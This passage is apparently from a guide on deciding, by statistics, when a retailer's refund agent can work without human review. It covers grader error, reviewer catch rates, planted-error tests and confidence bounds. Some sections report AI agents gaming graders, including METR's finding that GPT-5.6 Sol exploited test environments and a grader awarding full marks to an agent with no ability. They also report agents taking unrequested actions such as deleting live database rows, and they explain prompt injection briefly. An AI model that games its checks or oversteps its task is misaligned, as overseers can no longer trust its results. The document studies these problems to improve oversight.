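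False alarms are easy to correct when there are few of them. If the grader fails only five runs out of 1,000, staff can review all five and overturn any wrong verdicts. Misses are harder to find because they are among the 995 runs that passed. If five of those runs were actually failures and staff rechecked 100 of the 995 at random, they would have about a 59 percent chance of finding none of the five.

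### How many runs people have to check

The miss rate depends only on true failures, so checking successes doesn't help estimate it. If the true miss rate is about 50 percent, the number of failures needed is 1.96² × 0.25 divided by the square of the margin, using the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error. The table shows the results for an agent that fails in 1 percent of runs. The last column corrects the retailer's 995 passes using both ends of the miss-rate range.

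| Margin on the miss rate | True failures needed | Random runs people must check to find them | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points either way | 24 | About 2,400 | 98.3% to 99.3% |
| 10 points either way | 96 | About 9,600 | 98.8% to 99.2% |
| 5 points either way | 384 | About 38,400 | 98.9% to 99.1% |

Even the rough estimate in the first row puts the agent below the bar. (The ranges ignore chance variation in how many failures the 1,000 runs contained, so the real uncertainty is greater.) But checking 2,400 random runs makes no sense for a record of 1,000, because staff could grade all 1,000 themselves and do without the automatic grader.

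It is better to collect failures deliberately. Jarmak suggests a validation set with fixed numbers of routine, borderline and defective cases, for example 40 of each, because a natural sample of 100 might contain only two clear defects. The retailer could use refunds that staff rejected, successful disputes, and copies of good runs in which someone has changed the amount or the order number. If the grader missed 20 of 40 such failures, the margin of error on its miss rate would be about 15 percentage points either way.

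These failures must resemble the ones the agent produces. A grader that catches a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle may still miss a $44 refund with a plausible explanation. The correction would then use a miss rate that is too low and overstate the agent's success rate.

Recent work on language-model graders confirms that very small failure rates are hard to measure. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the runs and the checks on the grader. Suppose the retailer's staff check 40 failures and 80 successes, and find that the grader missed half the failures but raised no false alarms. If the grader passes 995 of 1,000 runs, the formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 96 to 100 percent for the true success rate. The interval is so wide because a grader with a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 percent could still raise no false alarms on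 80 successes, and that rate is several times the failure rate the retailer wants to measure. Staff can avoid this part of the uncertainty by reviewing every run that the grader marks as a failure.

The correction can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its grader's error rates from three examples, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated how often pairs of review comments were similar, using a classifier with a 3.2 percent false-alarm rate, so the analysis set any estimate to zero if the classifier flagged less than 3.2 percent of pairs. If a refund grader had the same false-alarm rate and nobody reviewed its alarms, a 0.5 percent failure rate would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

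*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator, 1 − *a* − *m*, approaches zero as the grader gets closer to guessing. The paper also considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the success rate in a human-checked sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's pass rates on all the runs and on that sample. Lee and colleagues argue that methods like PPI++ can be biased if the checked runs differ in kind from the rest, as they would if the retailer had deliberately collected failures. The Rogan-Gladen estimator avoids that bias if the grader's two error rates stay the same.

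That condition may not hold for long. A new version of the agent may make subtler mistakes, which the grader may miss more often. The retailer should therefore measure the miss rate again whenever it changes the agent or the grader.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

An agent can also pass by producing the evidence the grader looks for without doing the task, or by doing the task in a way the rules forbid. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the retailer's engineers revise the agent's instructions every week and keep the version that scores best. If the grader gives higher scores to confident closing messages, the versions they keep will tend to sound confident, whether or not more customers receive the right refund.

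Jarmak tested for this weakness by running an agent with no ability on every gradeable task in a large benchmark. Some graders gave it credit, and one gave it full marks. The retailer could run a similar test before it trusts a grader. Jarmak also wants the grading to run on a separate system, where the agent can't write its own verdict or choose which results to report.

Exploitation also invalidates the correction for grader error. The 50 percent miss rate came from ordinary failures, but a grader misses every run in which the agent successfully exploits it. Doubling the five known failures to ten would leave out all of those runs.

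An evaluator that detects cheating in a run has to decide how to count that run. METR (2026) had to decide this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

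The table gives METR's three estimates, with 95 percent intervals where METR reports them. The last column shows the same rules applied to an invented record of 985 genuine successes, 5 ordinary failures and 10 runs that passed by exploiting the grader, all for the refund agent.

| How the evaluator counts cheating runs | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Refund agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 98.5% |
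| Leaves them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 99.49% |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | 99.5% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

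The refund agent reaches the 99.5 percent bar only if the retailer counts the ten runs as successes. If the retailer leaves them out, the agent narrowly misses, and rounding to one decimal place would hide the miss. For promotion, these runs should count as failures, because exploiting the grader doesn't get a customer the right refund. The retailer should write this rule down with its exclusion rules before the first run. The rule applies only to cheating that somebody detects, so a run with undetected cheating still counts as a success in every row.

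## What user approvals and corrections measure

The retailer's staff approve every refund before the agent pays it, so the log already contains a human decision on each proposal. A reviewer who cuts a refund from $80 to $40 has found an error, but an approval is evidence about the agent's performance only if the reviewer would have noticed something wrong.

### Five rates from twelve runs

Suppose twelve customers each ask an agent for a refund on a $40 kettle. In ten of these runs, the agent proposes a refund and a staff member reviews it. In the other two, a staff member who is watching takes over before the agent proposes anything.

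| Run | Agent's proposal | Staff member's response | After the dispute period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $40 | Approved unchanged | Refund stands |
| 6 | $40 | Approved unchanged | Reversed: the claim was fraudulent |
| 7 | $80 | Cut to $40 and approved | Refund stands |
| 8 | $25 | Raised to $40 and approved | Reversed: the order had already had a refund |
| 9 | $40 | Rejected | Rejection stands |
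| 10 | $40 | Rejected | Customer won $40 through her bank |
| 11 and 12 | None | Stopped the agent and took over | Not applicable |

Five rates describe these runs.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of reviewed proposals that staff approve, changed or not | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Unmodified approval rate | Share of reviewed proposals that staff accept without changing them | 6 of 10 | 60% |
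| Modification rate | Share of reviewed proposals that staff change and then approve | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Interruption rate | Share of runs in which a person stops the agent before it finishes | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Later reversal rate | Share of paid refunds that the retailer later finds to be wrong | 2 of 8 | 25% |

Modified and rejected proposals together give the correction rate, which is 40 percent here.

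The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to misread because it includes proposals that staff corrected before approving. If the agent proposed an $80 refund for every $40 kettle, and staff fixed the amount each time, its approval rate would be 100 percent and its unmodified approval rate zero. A payment system that logged only the final click would record the approvals but not the corrections. If the retailer then removed the approval step, the agent would refund every customer twice the correct amount.

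Modifications can make an agent look less accurate than it is. If a reviewer always rewrites the agent's greeting, every proposal she reviews counts as modified, even if all the refunds are right. The log therefore needs to show which field the reviewer changed, so that the retailer can distinguish changes to the refund amount from changes to the greeting.

Even the unmodified approval rate can match the share of correct proposals by coincidence. Six of the ten proposals were correct, and staff approved six unchanged, but the totals match only because two mistakes cancelled out. Staff approved the fraudulent claim in run 6 and rejected a valid one in run 10. The first three rates exclude the interrupted runs, which never produced a proposal. Counting those runs as failures would lower the unmodified approval rate to 50 percent.

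### Why a low correction rate is ambiguous

If reviewers correct only proposals that are wrong, the correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers catch. A correction rate of 1 percent could equally mean that the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10 percent of the time and they catch one error in ten. In the second case, 9 percent of proposals already go through with errors, and promotion would raise that to 10 percent.

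Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, acknowledge this weakness in their own scheme, which uses a low correction rate as one condition for promotion. They recommend monitoring the engagement of whoever fills the reviewer's role at the retailer, and periodically planting errors as a check. Their pilot doesn't test the idea, because a language model scores the outputs before any person has seen them.

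The concern predates language models. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed empirical studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids, and distinguished two problems. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias leads people using an imperfect decision aid to make omission errors, where they fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, where they follow its incorrect advice.

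Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. An employee who approves refunds between live chats is in the situation that produces complacency. Telling her to concentrate probably won't help much, and a second signature from a colleague who can see her approval probably won't either. The review predates language-model agents, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when people review an agent's proposals.

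### What Claude Code users approve and interrupt

Developers who use Claude Code make decisions like those of the retailer's staff many times a day. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, using interactive sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

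Anthropic infers that experienced users don't supervise less, but switch from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company also names other explanations. Claude Code's default was manual approval, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also probably trusted the tool more than average to begin with.

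The stakes were also higher during the period the study covers, because the classifier that now screens actions was not yet available. It arrived in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

An interruption isn't necessarily a correction. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 percent, the user had changed their mind. A 9 percent interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent made errors 9 percent of the time. An agent that runs overnight with nobody watching has an interruption rate of zero, however badly it performs.

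The number of interventions is more informative alongside a success rate. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the success rate had stayed flat or fallen, the same drop in interventions could have meant that people had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so this evidence also depends on a grader.

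The approval figures for individual prompts are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 percent of prompts, compared with 93 percent in an earlier post. The implied fall in refusals, from 7 percent to 3 percent, could mean that the agent had improved, that users had become less careful, or that the company had counted a different mix of prompts. Users do refuse some requests, including 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

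The figure also covers only the prompts that users still see. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Similarly, if the retailer promotes the agent on small refunds first, the approval rate afterwards will cover only the larger refunds that staff still review, so it won't be comparable with the old one.

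### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

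143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

This decline matters for promotion because it can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. If an agent consistently got 10 percent of its proposals wrong and the catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent, the correction rate would fall from 1.7 to 0.5 percent of proposals. An operator who looked only at corrections would think the agent had become three times as reliable.

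The exact numbers probably don't apply to refunds. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Still, the planted commands were obvious, and subtler errors would presumably have been harder to catch. The study measures typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In an earlier post, Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

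Real sessions can also contain serious harm despite manual approval. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that had production-level consequences, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

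### Code merged without a second reader

Some agent-written code enters a project without any recorded human review. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, developers and agents propose changes in pull requests, and merging a pull request adds its changes to the project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3 percent of them.

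The share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3 percent for Claude Code to 87.5 percent for Cursor, another coding agent. But the sample had only 230 pull requests across six agents, an average of about 38 per agent.

Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so if a developer read every line of her agent's code and then merged it herself, the code would still be counted as having "no reviewer." A listed reviewer may not have read any of the code. Amplifying also leaves out private projects, where companies may have stricter rules.

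The merge rate is a poor substitute for an approval rate. In Amplifying's figures, Claude Code has the highest merge rate, at 91.5 percent, and the lowest review rate. Part of that merge rate may reflect developers accepting their own agents' work. But a low review rate doesn't reliably go with a high merge rate. Another agent, Jules, has a review rate of only 37.5 percent and the lowest merge rate, at 43.3 percent.

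### How often a person has to step in

If reviewers tire after 50 prompts, one remedy is to send them fewer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how much an agent depends on people. The paper deals with defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The defence software labels all data as trusted or untrusted and tracks who may read it. A consequential tool call needs a person's approval unless the labels satisfy a written policy.

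For a run τ, let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check. The measures are:

- Human-in-the-loop load (HITL load): the sum of *v*(τ) over all tasks that the agent completes.
- Task completion rate within *k* interventions (TCR@*k*): the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) no greater than *k*.

Suppose the refund agent attempts five tasks. It completes four, which need 0, 1, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fifth after asking nine times. Its HITL load is 6. TCR@0 is 20 percent, TCR@1 is 60 percent and TCR@4 is 80 percent. Allowing more approvals would not raise the completion rate further.

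Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent design, Prudentia, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3 percent of tasks without intervention. Prudentia completed 59.1 percent, because it plans its work to avoid calls that would fail a policy check. It also reduced the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load by a factor of up to 2.9.

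No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every call in a run that ends well, and they leave out failed runs because a real user would probably give up on them. The nine requests in the failed refund task therefore add nothing to the load, although somebody at the retailer would have had to answer them. An agent could lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals.

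The load also depends on how much each request covers. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks the agent to work through ten items in an email. The user can approve each action individually or declare the email trustworthy once, after which the agent does all ten on its own. The second option reduces the load from 10 to 1, though the user authorises the same work. Similarly, a retailer could let staff approve refunds in batches of 20, which would cut clicks by 95 percent, but staff would probably consider each refund less carefully.

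Fewer approval requests may well lead to better attention, but these measures can't show it. The policy check also covers only security. As Kolluri and colleagues point out, it doesn't catch a model that misreads the task, so a refund of the wrong amount to the right customer could pass without anyone being asked to approve it.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The retailer can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the queue. Suppose it adds ten wrong refunds, such as one for an order already refunded, and staff catch six, which gives an estimated catch rate of 60 percent. If the five failures in the agent's record were all errors that staff caught, the agent probably made about 5 / 0.6 = 8.3 errors, and about three wrong refunds went through. Its success rate would then be about 99.2 percent, below the bar.

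Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26 to 88 percent, which implies between about 6 and 19 real errors and a success rate between 98.1 and 99.4 percent. These ranges ignore chance variation in the five real errors that staff found. Measuring a catch rate near 60 percent to within 10 points either way takes about 92 planted errors, or 4,600 real proposals if one error is planted for every 50.

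Airports have long used the same method. Their software inserts images of prohibited items, such as weapons, into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find. It also advises allowing for differences in difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded suitcase is harder to spot than one lying flat. The retailer's planted refunds would need the same variety, including both small and large overpayments.

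Planting errors also changes how people review. Baggage screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they get used to answering that a bag is clear. If the agent makes an error in one of every 200 proposals and the retailer plants one in every 20, staff will see errors far more often than usual and may catch a larger share of them. The measured catch rate would then overstate the rate in ordinary weeks. Planting errors year-round avoids this mismatch and may keep staff more alert, but it takes up their time. The retailer must also block payment on every planted refund and keep planted refunds out of the agent's record.

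Jarmak notes that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed, so a low catch rate may not be her fault. If staff miss every duplicate refund, the retailer should check whether the approval screen shows earlier refunds before blaming them.

### Blind second reviews and later reversals

In a blind second review, another employee decides the case without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Ideally she doesn't see the agent's proposal either, and works out the refund from the customer's messages and the order. This can reveal errors the first reviewer missed, as well as wrong corrections like the one in run 10, where staff rejected a valid claim.

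Two independent reviews also allow an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds six errors and the second finds five, with three on both lists. The first reviewer found three of the five errors on the second's list, so she catches about 60 percent of errors, and the total is about 6 / 0.6 = 10. Together they found eight different errors, which leaves about two that neither found.

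This method works only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Anthropic's experiment can be used to test this, with the classifier as the second reviewer. People caught 143 of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 937, with 137 in common. The same arithmetic gives an estimated total of 978, which would mean both missed 35. The real total was 1,053, so both missed 110. Two employees with the same training and the same screen might miss even more of the same errors.

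Later reversals provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the time of review. The retailer can read them together with corrections.

| | Few later reversals | Many later reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Few corrections | A reliable agent, or errors that nobody reports | Inattentive reviewers, or errors that were invisible at review |
| Many corrections | A weak agent with good reviewers, or reviewers who change things needlessly | A weak agent, and reviewers who miss errors or add their own |

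Assigning proposals to reviewers at random helps show how much correction rates depend on the reviewer. If one reviewer corrects 3 percent and another 0.5 percent over a few thousand proposals each, the difference must come mainly from the reviewers, because the same agent produced both sets. Reversals can then help show whether the first reviewer is too strict or the second too lenient.

But reversals arrive weeks late, and overpaid customers may never report the mistake. So a low number of corrections and reversals is reasonable evidence that the agent isn't underpaying customers, but much weaker evidence that it isn't overpaying them. To find overpayments, the retailer has to recheck a random sample of approved refunds against its order records.

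## How many runs a success-rate threshold needs

The retailer's rule requires a 99.5 percent success rate over 1,000 runs. The required rate should depend on what failures and reviews cost, and the number of runs on how sure the retailer wants to be that the agent meets that rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, makes the same distinction. Its threshold reflects how much risk the operator accepts, and its confidence level accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, and suggests more runs where mistakes cost more.

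### Working out the bar from costs

Suppose a review takes $2 of staff time, reviewers catch 80 percent of failures, and a failure that gets through costs $400 on average, counting lost customers and the occasional fraud. Let *q* be the agent's failure probability, which is one minus its true success probability. Reviewing a run then saves 0.8 × $400 × *q*, or $320*q*, on average. Review pays for itself only if that is more than $2, so the break-even failure probability is

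*q* = 2 / (0.8 × 400) = 0.00625, or 0.625 percent.

The agent should therefore work without review if it succeeds more than 99.375 percent of the time. A threshold of 99.5 percent is slightly stricter. Other costs would give very different thresholds.

| Cost of a review | Cost of an uncaught failure | Share of failures reviewers catch | Break-even success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $40 | 80% | 93.75% |
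| $2 | $400 | 80% | 99.375% |
| $2 | $4,000 | 80% | 99.94% |
| $2 | $400 | 17% | 97.1% |

The last row uses the catch rate that Anthropic measured early in its testers' sessions. Inattentive reviewers lower the threshold, because removing a check that rarely works loses little. The arithmetic is right, but a retailer with such reviewers should probably try to improve its reviews before removing them.

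The catch rate is also an estimate. In the earlier example, the ten planted refunds showed only that it was between 26 and 88 percent. With the other costs unchanged, the break-even success probability could be anywhere from 98.1 to 99.4 percent. An average cost per failure also hides the rare loss that the retailer could not absorb, which needs separate treatment.

### The binomial model and the exact bound

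If an agent fails each of *n* runs independently with probability *q*, the number of failures *X* follows the binomial distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with *k* failures, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sequences. Adding the terms for zero to five failures gives the chance of five or fewer. For *n* = 1,000 and *q* = 1 percent, that chance is 6.6 percent.

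The retailer has the opposite problem, since it knows the number of failures and wants to estimate *q*. Clopper and Pearson published the standard solution in 1934. Their upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of *q* at which a record this good or better would occur only 5 percent of the time. For five failures in 1,000 runs, the upper bound is 1.05 percent, so the lower bound on the true success probability is 98.95 percent.

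A two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions and puts 2.5 percent on each side. For the refund agent it runs from 98.84 to 99.84 percent. The record is therefore compatible with an agent that fails in one run in a hundred, and also with one that fails in one run in five hundred. (The 95 percent describes the method and isn't the probability that this particular agent lies in this particular interval.)

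Statisticians call the bound "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation. NIST, the US standards institute, has a separate procedure of this kind for small samples and small numbers of failures. The usual normal approximation would give the refund agent an interval of 99.06 to 99.94 percent, which is too high at both ends. For a record with no failures, it fails completely and gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent.

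The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.
- The agent and the mix of requests stay the same throughout.
- The retailer chose the number of runs in advance and did not stop when the figures looked good.
- The labels are right.

Requests may still differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own success probability and treats every attempt at it as a random draw with that probability. If the agent attempts each refund request once, and each request is a new random draw from the same population, the number of failures is still binomial, with *q* equal to the average failure probability. But 20 attempts at each of 50 requests would not be equivalent to one attempt at each of 1,000 different requests.

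An experimenter can arrange this independence. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) drew a new request and a new set of misleading tools for each of their 1,000 trials. The retailer cannot choose which requests it receives, and a faulty batch of kettles may bring in forty similar complaints in a week.

When a decision depends on two estimated rates, both need a bound. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, computes Clopper-Pearson upper limits for two quantities from the same log and divides the permitted error between them. The retailer could do this for its failure rate and catch rate, with a permitted error of 2.5 percent for each. The upper limits are 1.16 percent for failures and 88 percent for catches. At an 88 percent catch rate, review pays for itself if the failure rate is above 0.57 percent. The upper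 limit of 1.16 percent is above that, so on this cautious reading the retailer should keep review.

### Demonstrating 99.5 percent

The refund agent succeeded in 99.5 percent of its logged runs, but showing that its true success probability is at least 99.5 percent requires a better record. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an identity that makes the required record easy to find. The upper bound on *q* is at or below the target failure probability exactly when an agent that fails with that probability would match or beat the observed record no more than 5 percent of the time.

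For a record without failures, the condition is 0.995^*n* ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6, so the agent needs 598 clean runs. In 1,000 runs, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.5 percent has no failures 0.7 percent of the time, at most one failure 4.0 percent of the time and at most two 12.4 percent of the time. The retailer can therefore allow at most one failure in 1,000 runs, but its agent had five.

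An agent with five failures would need a much longer record. The last column shows how often an agent with a true success probability of 99.9 percent would pass each test.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to demonstrate 99.5% | Lowest observed success rate that passes | Chance that a 99.9% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 100% | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 99.89% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 99.84% | 87% |
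| 5 | 2,100 | 99.76% | 98% |

All four tests promote an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. The test with the fewest runs fails an agent with a 99.9 percent success rate almost half the time, because it allows no mistakes.

Higher confidence also requires more runs. A retailer would need 460 clean runs for 90 percent confidence and 919 for 99 percent. The example in *CORE-RL* requires only about 45 clean episodes for 90 percent confidence, because it allows a failure rate of up to 5 percent.

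For a record without failures, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on *q* at about 3/*n*. The rule works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small. For a target of 0.5 percent it gives 600 runs, two more than the exact answer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and limited it to samples of more than 30 patients.

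Under the same rule, the number of clean runs needed rises quickly as the threshold gets stricter. If an uncaught failure cost the retailer $4,000 instead of $400, demonstrating the break-even rate would take 4,792 clean runs instead of 478. At 100 refunds a week, that is 48 weeks instead of five. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion, which would require three billion clean runs by the 3/*n* rule. It proposes analysing the program's code to cover most inputs without sampling, but no comparable method currently exists for a language model's behaviour.

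A clean record also limits only the failure probability of a single run, but an operator may care about the result of many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, where a clean record means that the agent never succeeds. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each. At 97.5 percent confidence, these 40 results support a claim that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the paper's standard bound supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the claim holds for only 10 attempts.

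Refund fraud could work similarly. A fraudster who must pass four of the agent's checks is more dangerous if he can retry the check that stopped him than if he has to start a new request.

### Who passes and who is held back

*Available Guardrails* expresses the test as a binomial probability, so the retailer can calculate before the first run how often agents with different success rates would pass. The table compares the retailer's current rule with the stricter rule for demonstrating a 99.5 percent success rate.

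| True success probability | Passes with up to 5 failures in 1,000 | Passes with at most 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 7% | 0.05% |
| 99.5% | 62% | 4% |
| 99.7% | 92% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 74% |

The present rule rarely holds back a good agent, but it sometimes promotes one with a 99.0 percent success rate. The strict rule almost never promotes that agent, but it holds back one in four agents at 99.9 percent and most of those at 99.8 percent. With 1,000 runs, the retailer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

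Promoting an agent changes the expected cost of a run by $320*q* − $2. Promoting an agent with a 99.0 percent success rate adds $1.20 per run, or about $6,200 over a year of 5,200 refunds. Promoting one with a 99.9 percent success rate saves $1.68 per run, so holding it back costs about $8,700 a year.

Suppose every candidate agent has a success rate of either 99.0 or 99.9 percent. The lenient rule is then cheaper unless more than about 85 percent of the candidates are the weaker kind. This result assumes that each failure costs $400. At $4,000 per failure, even the 99.9 percent agent should stay under review.

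More runs reduce both kinds of mistake, but the number needed rises steeply as the agent's true success rate approaches the threshold, as *CORE-RL* also finds. The next table gives the approximate number of runs for a test that an agent with a 99.5 percent success rate passes at most 5 percent of the time and a better agent passes at least 80 percent of the time.

| True success probability of the better agent | Runs needed | Time at 100 runs a week |
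|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,300 | 3 months |
| 99.8% | 2,400 | 6 months |
| 99.7% | 6,300 | 14 months |
| 99.6% | 28,000 | More than 5 years |

Five years is too long to wait to promote a refund agent, and the model would change long before then. A retailer with 100 refunds a week can realistically show that an agent meets a 99.5 percent bar only if the agent's true success rate is well above it.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for agents, builds this caution into its verdicts. An agent passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval clears the threshold, and the paper proves that an agent below the threshold passes no more often than the stated error rate. The proof uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, while the software uses the similar Wilson interval. Both give the refund agent a lower limit of 98.8 percent. Because the method uses a two-sided interval, it allows only a 2.5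 percent chance of a wrong pass at the usual 95 percent setting. By the Clopper-Pearson interval, an agent would then pass with 736 runs and no failures, but not with 1,000 runs and one failure.

### A Bayesian calculation under two priors

A manager is most likely to ask how probable it is that the agent meets the bar. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, which the exact bound does not, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the retailer believed about *q* before the runs.

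A beta distribution is a convenient prior here because Beta(*a*, *b*) has the same effect as adding *a* failures and *b* successes to the record. After *k* failures in *n* runs, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and its mean is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The first prior below treats all values of *q* as equally likely. The second is for a sceptical retailer whose earlier agents failed about 2 percent of the time and who counts that experience as equal to 100 runs.

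| | Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical prior, Beta(2, 98) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 1 failure in 2 runs | 2 failures in 100 runs |
| Mean failure probability after 5 failures in 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| Chance that the agent is at 99.5% or better | 38% | 31% |
| Chance that it is above the 99.375% break-even | 60% | 53% |
| Expected effect of promotion per run | Saves 8 cents | Loses 4 cents |

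Under either prior, an agent whose log exactly meets the bar probably has a true rate that falls short of it. The priors lead to different promotion decisions, because one mean lies just below the break-even rate of 0.625 percent and the other just above. But the difference is only a few cents per run, so when a record is this close to break-even, the retailer loses little on average whichever way it decides.

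The strict test gave a firmer answer because it is designed to prevent wrong promotions 95 percent of the time, whatever a wrong refusal costs. That makes sense if the operator can't estimate the cost of failure or doesn't trust its estimate. A retailer with reliable cost figures has good reason to use them directly.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) similarly advises using all the available information when a record has no failures, and warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire in later calculations. For example, if the retailer put the refund agent's upper bound of 1.05 percent into the cost formula, it would value each review at $3.35, although the uniform prior gives an expected value of $1.92, and it would be applying caution in both the bound and the decision.

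The paper also points out that priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 598 runs without a failure, the mean failure probability is 0.17 percent under the uniform prior and half that under another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5).

A team that wants its agent promoted could also choose a favourable prior. If it gave full weight to 1,000 runs of an earlier version, two of which failed, the chance that the new agent meets the bar would rise to 87 percent. The retailer should therefore agree on the prior before anyone sees the record, and ask whether the old version's runs should count that much.

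### What 10 to 50 runs can show

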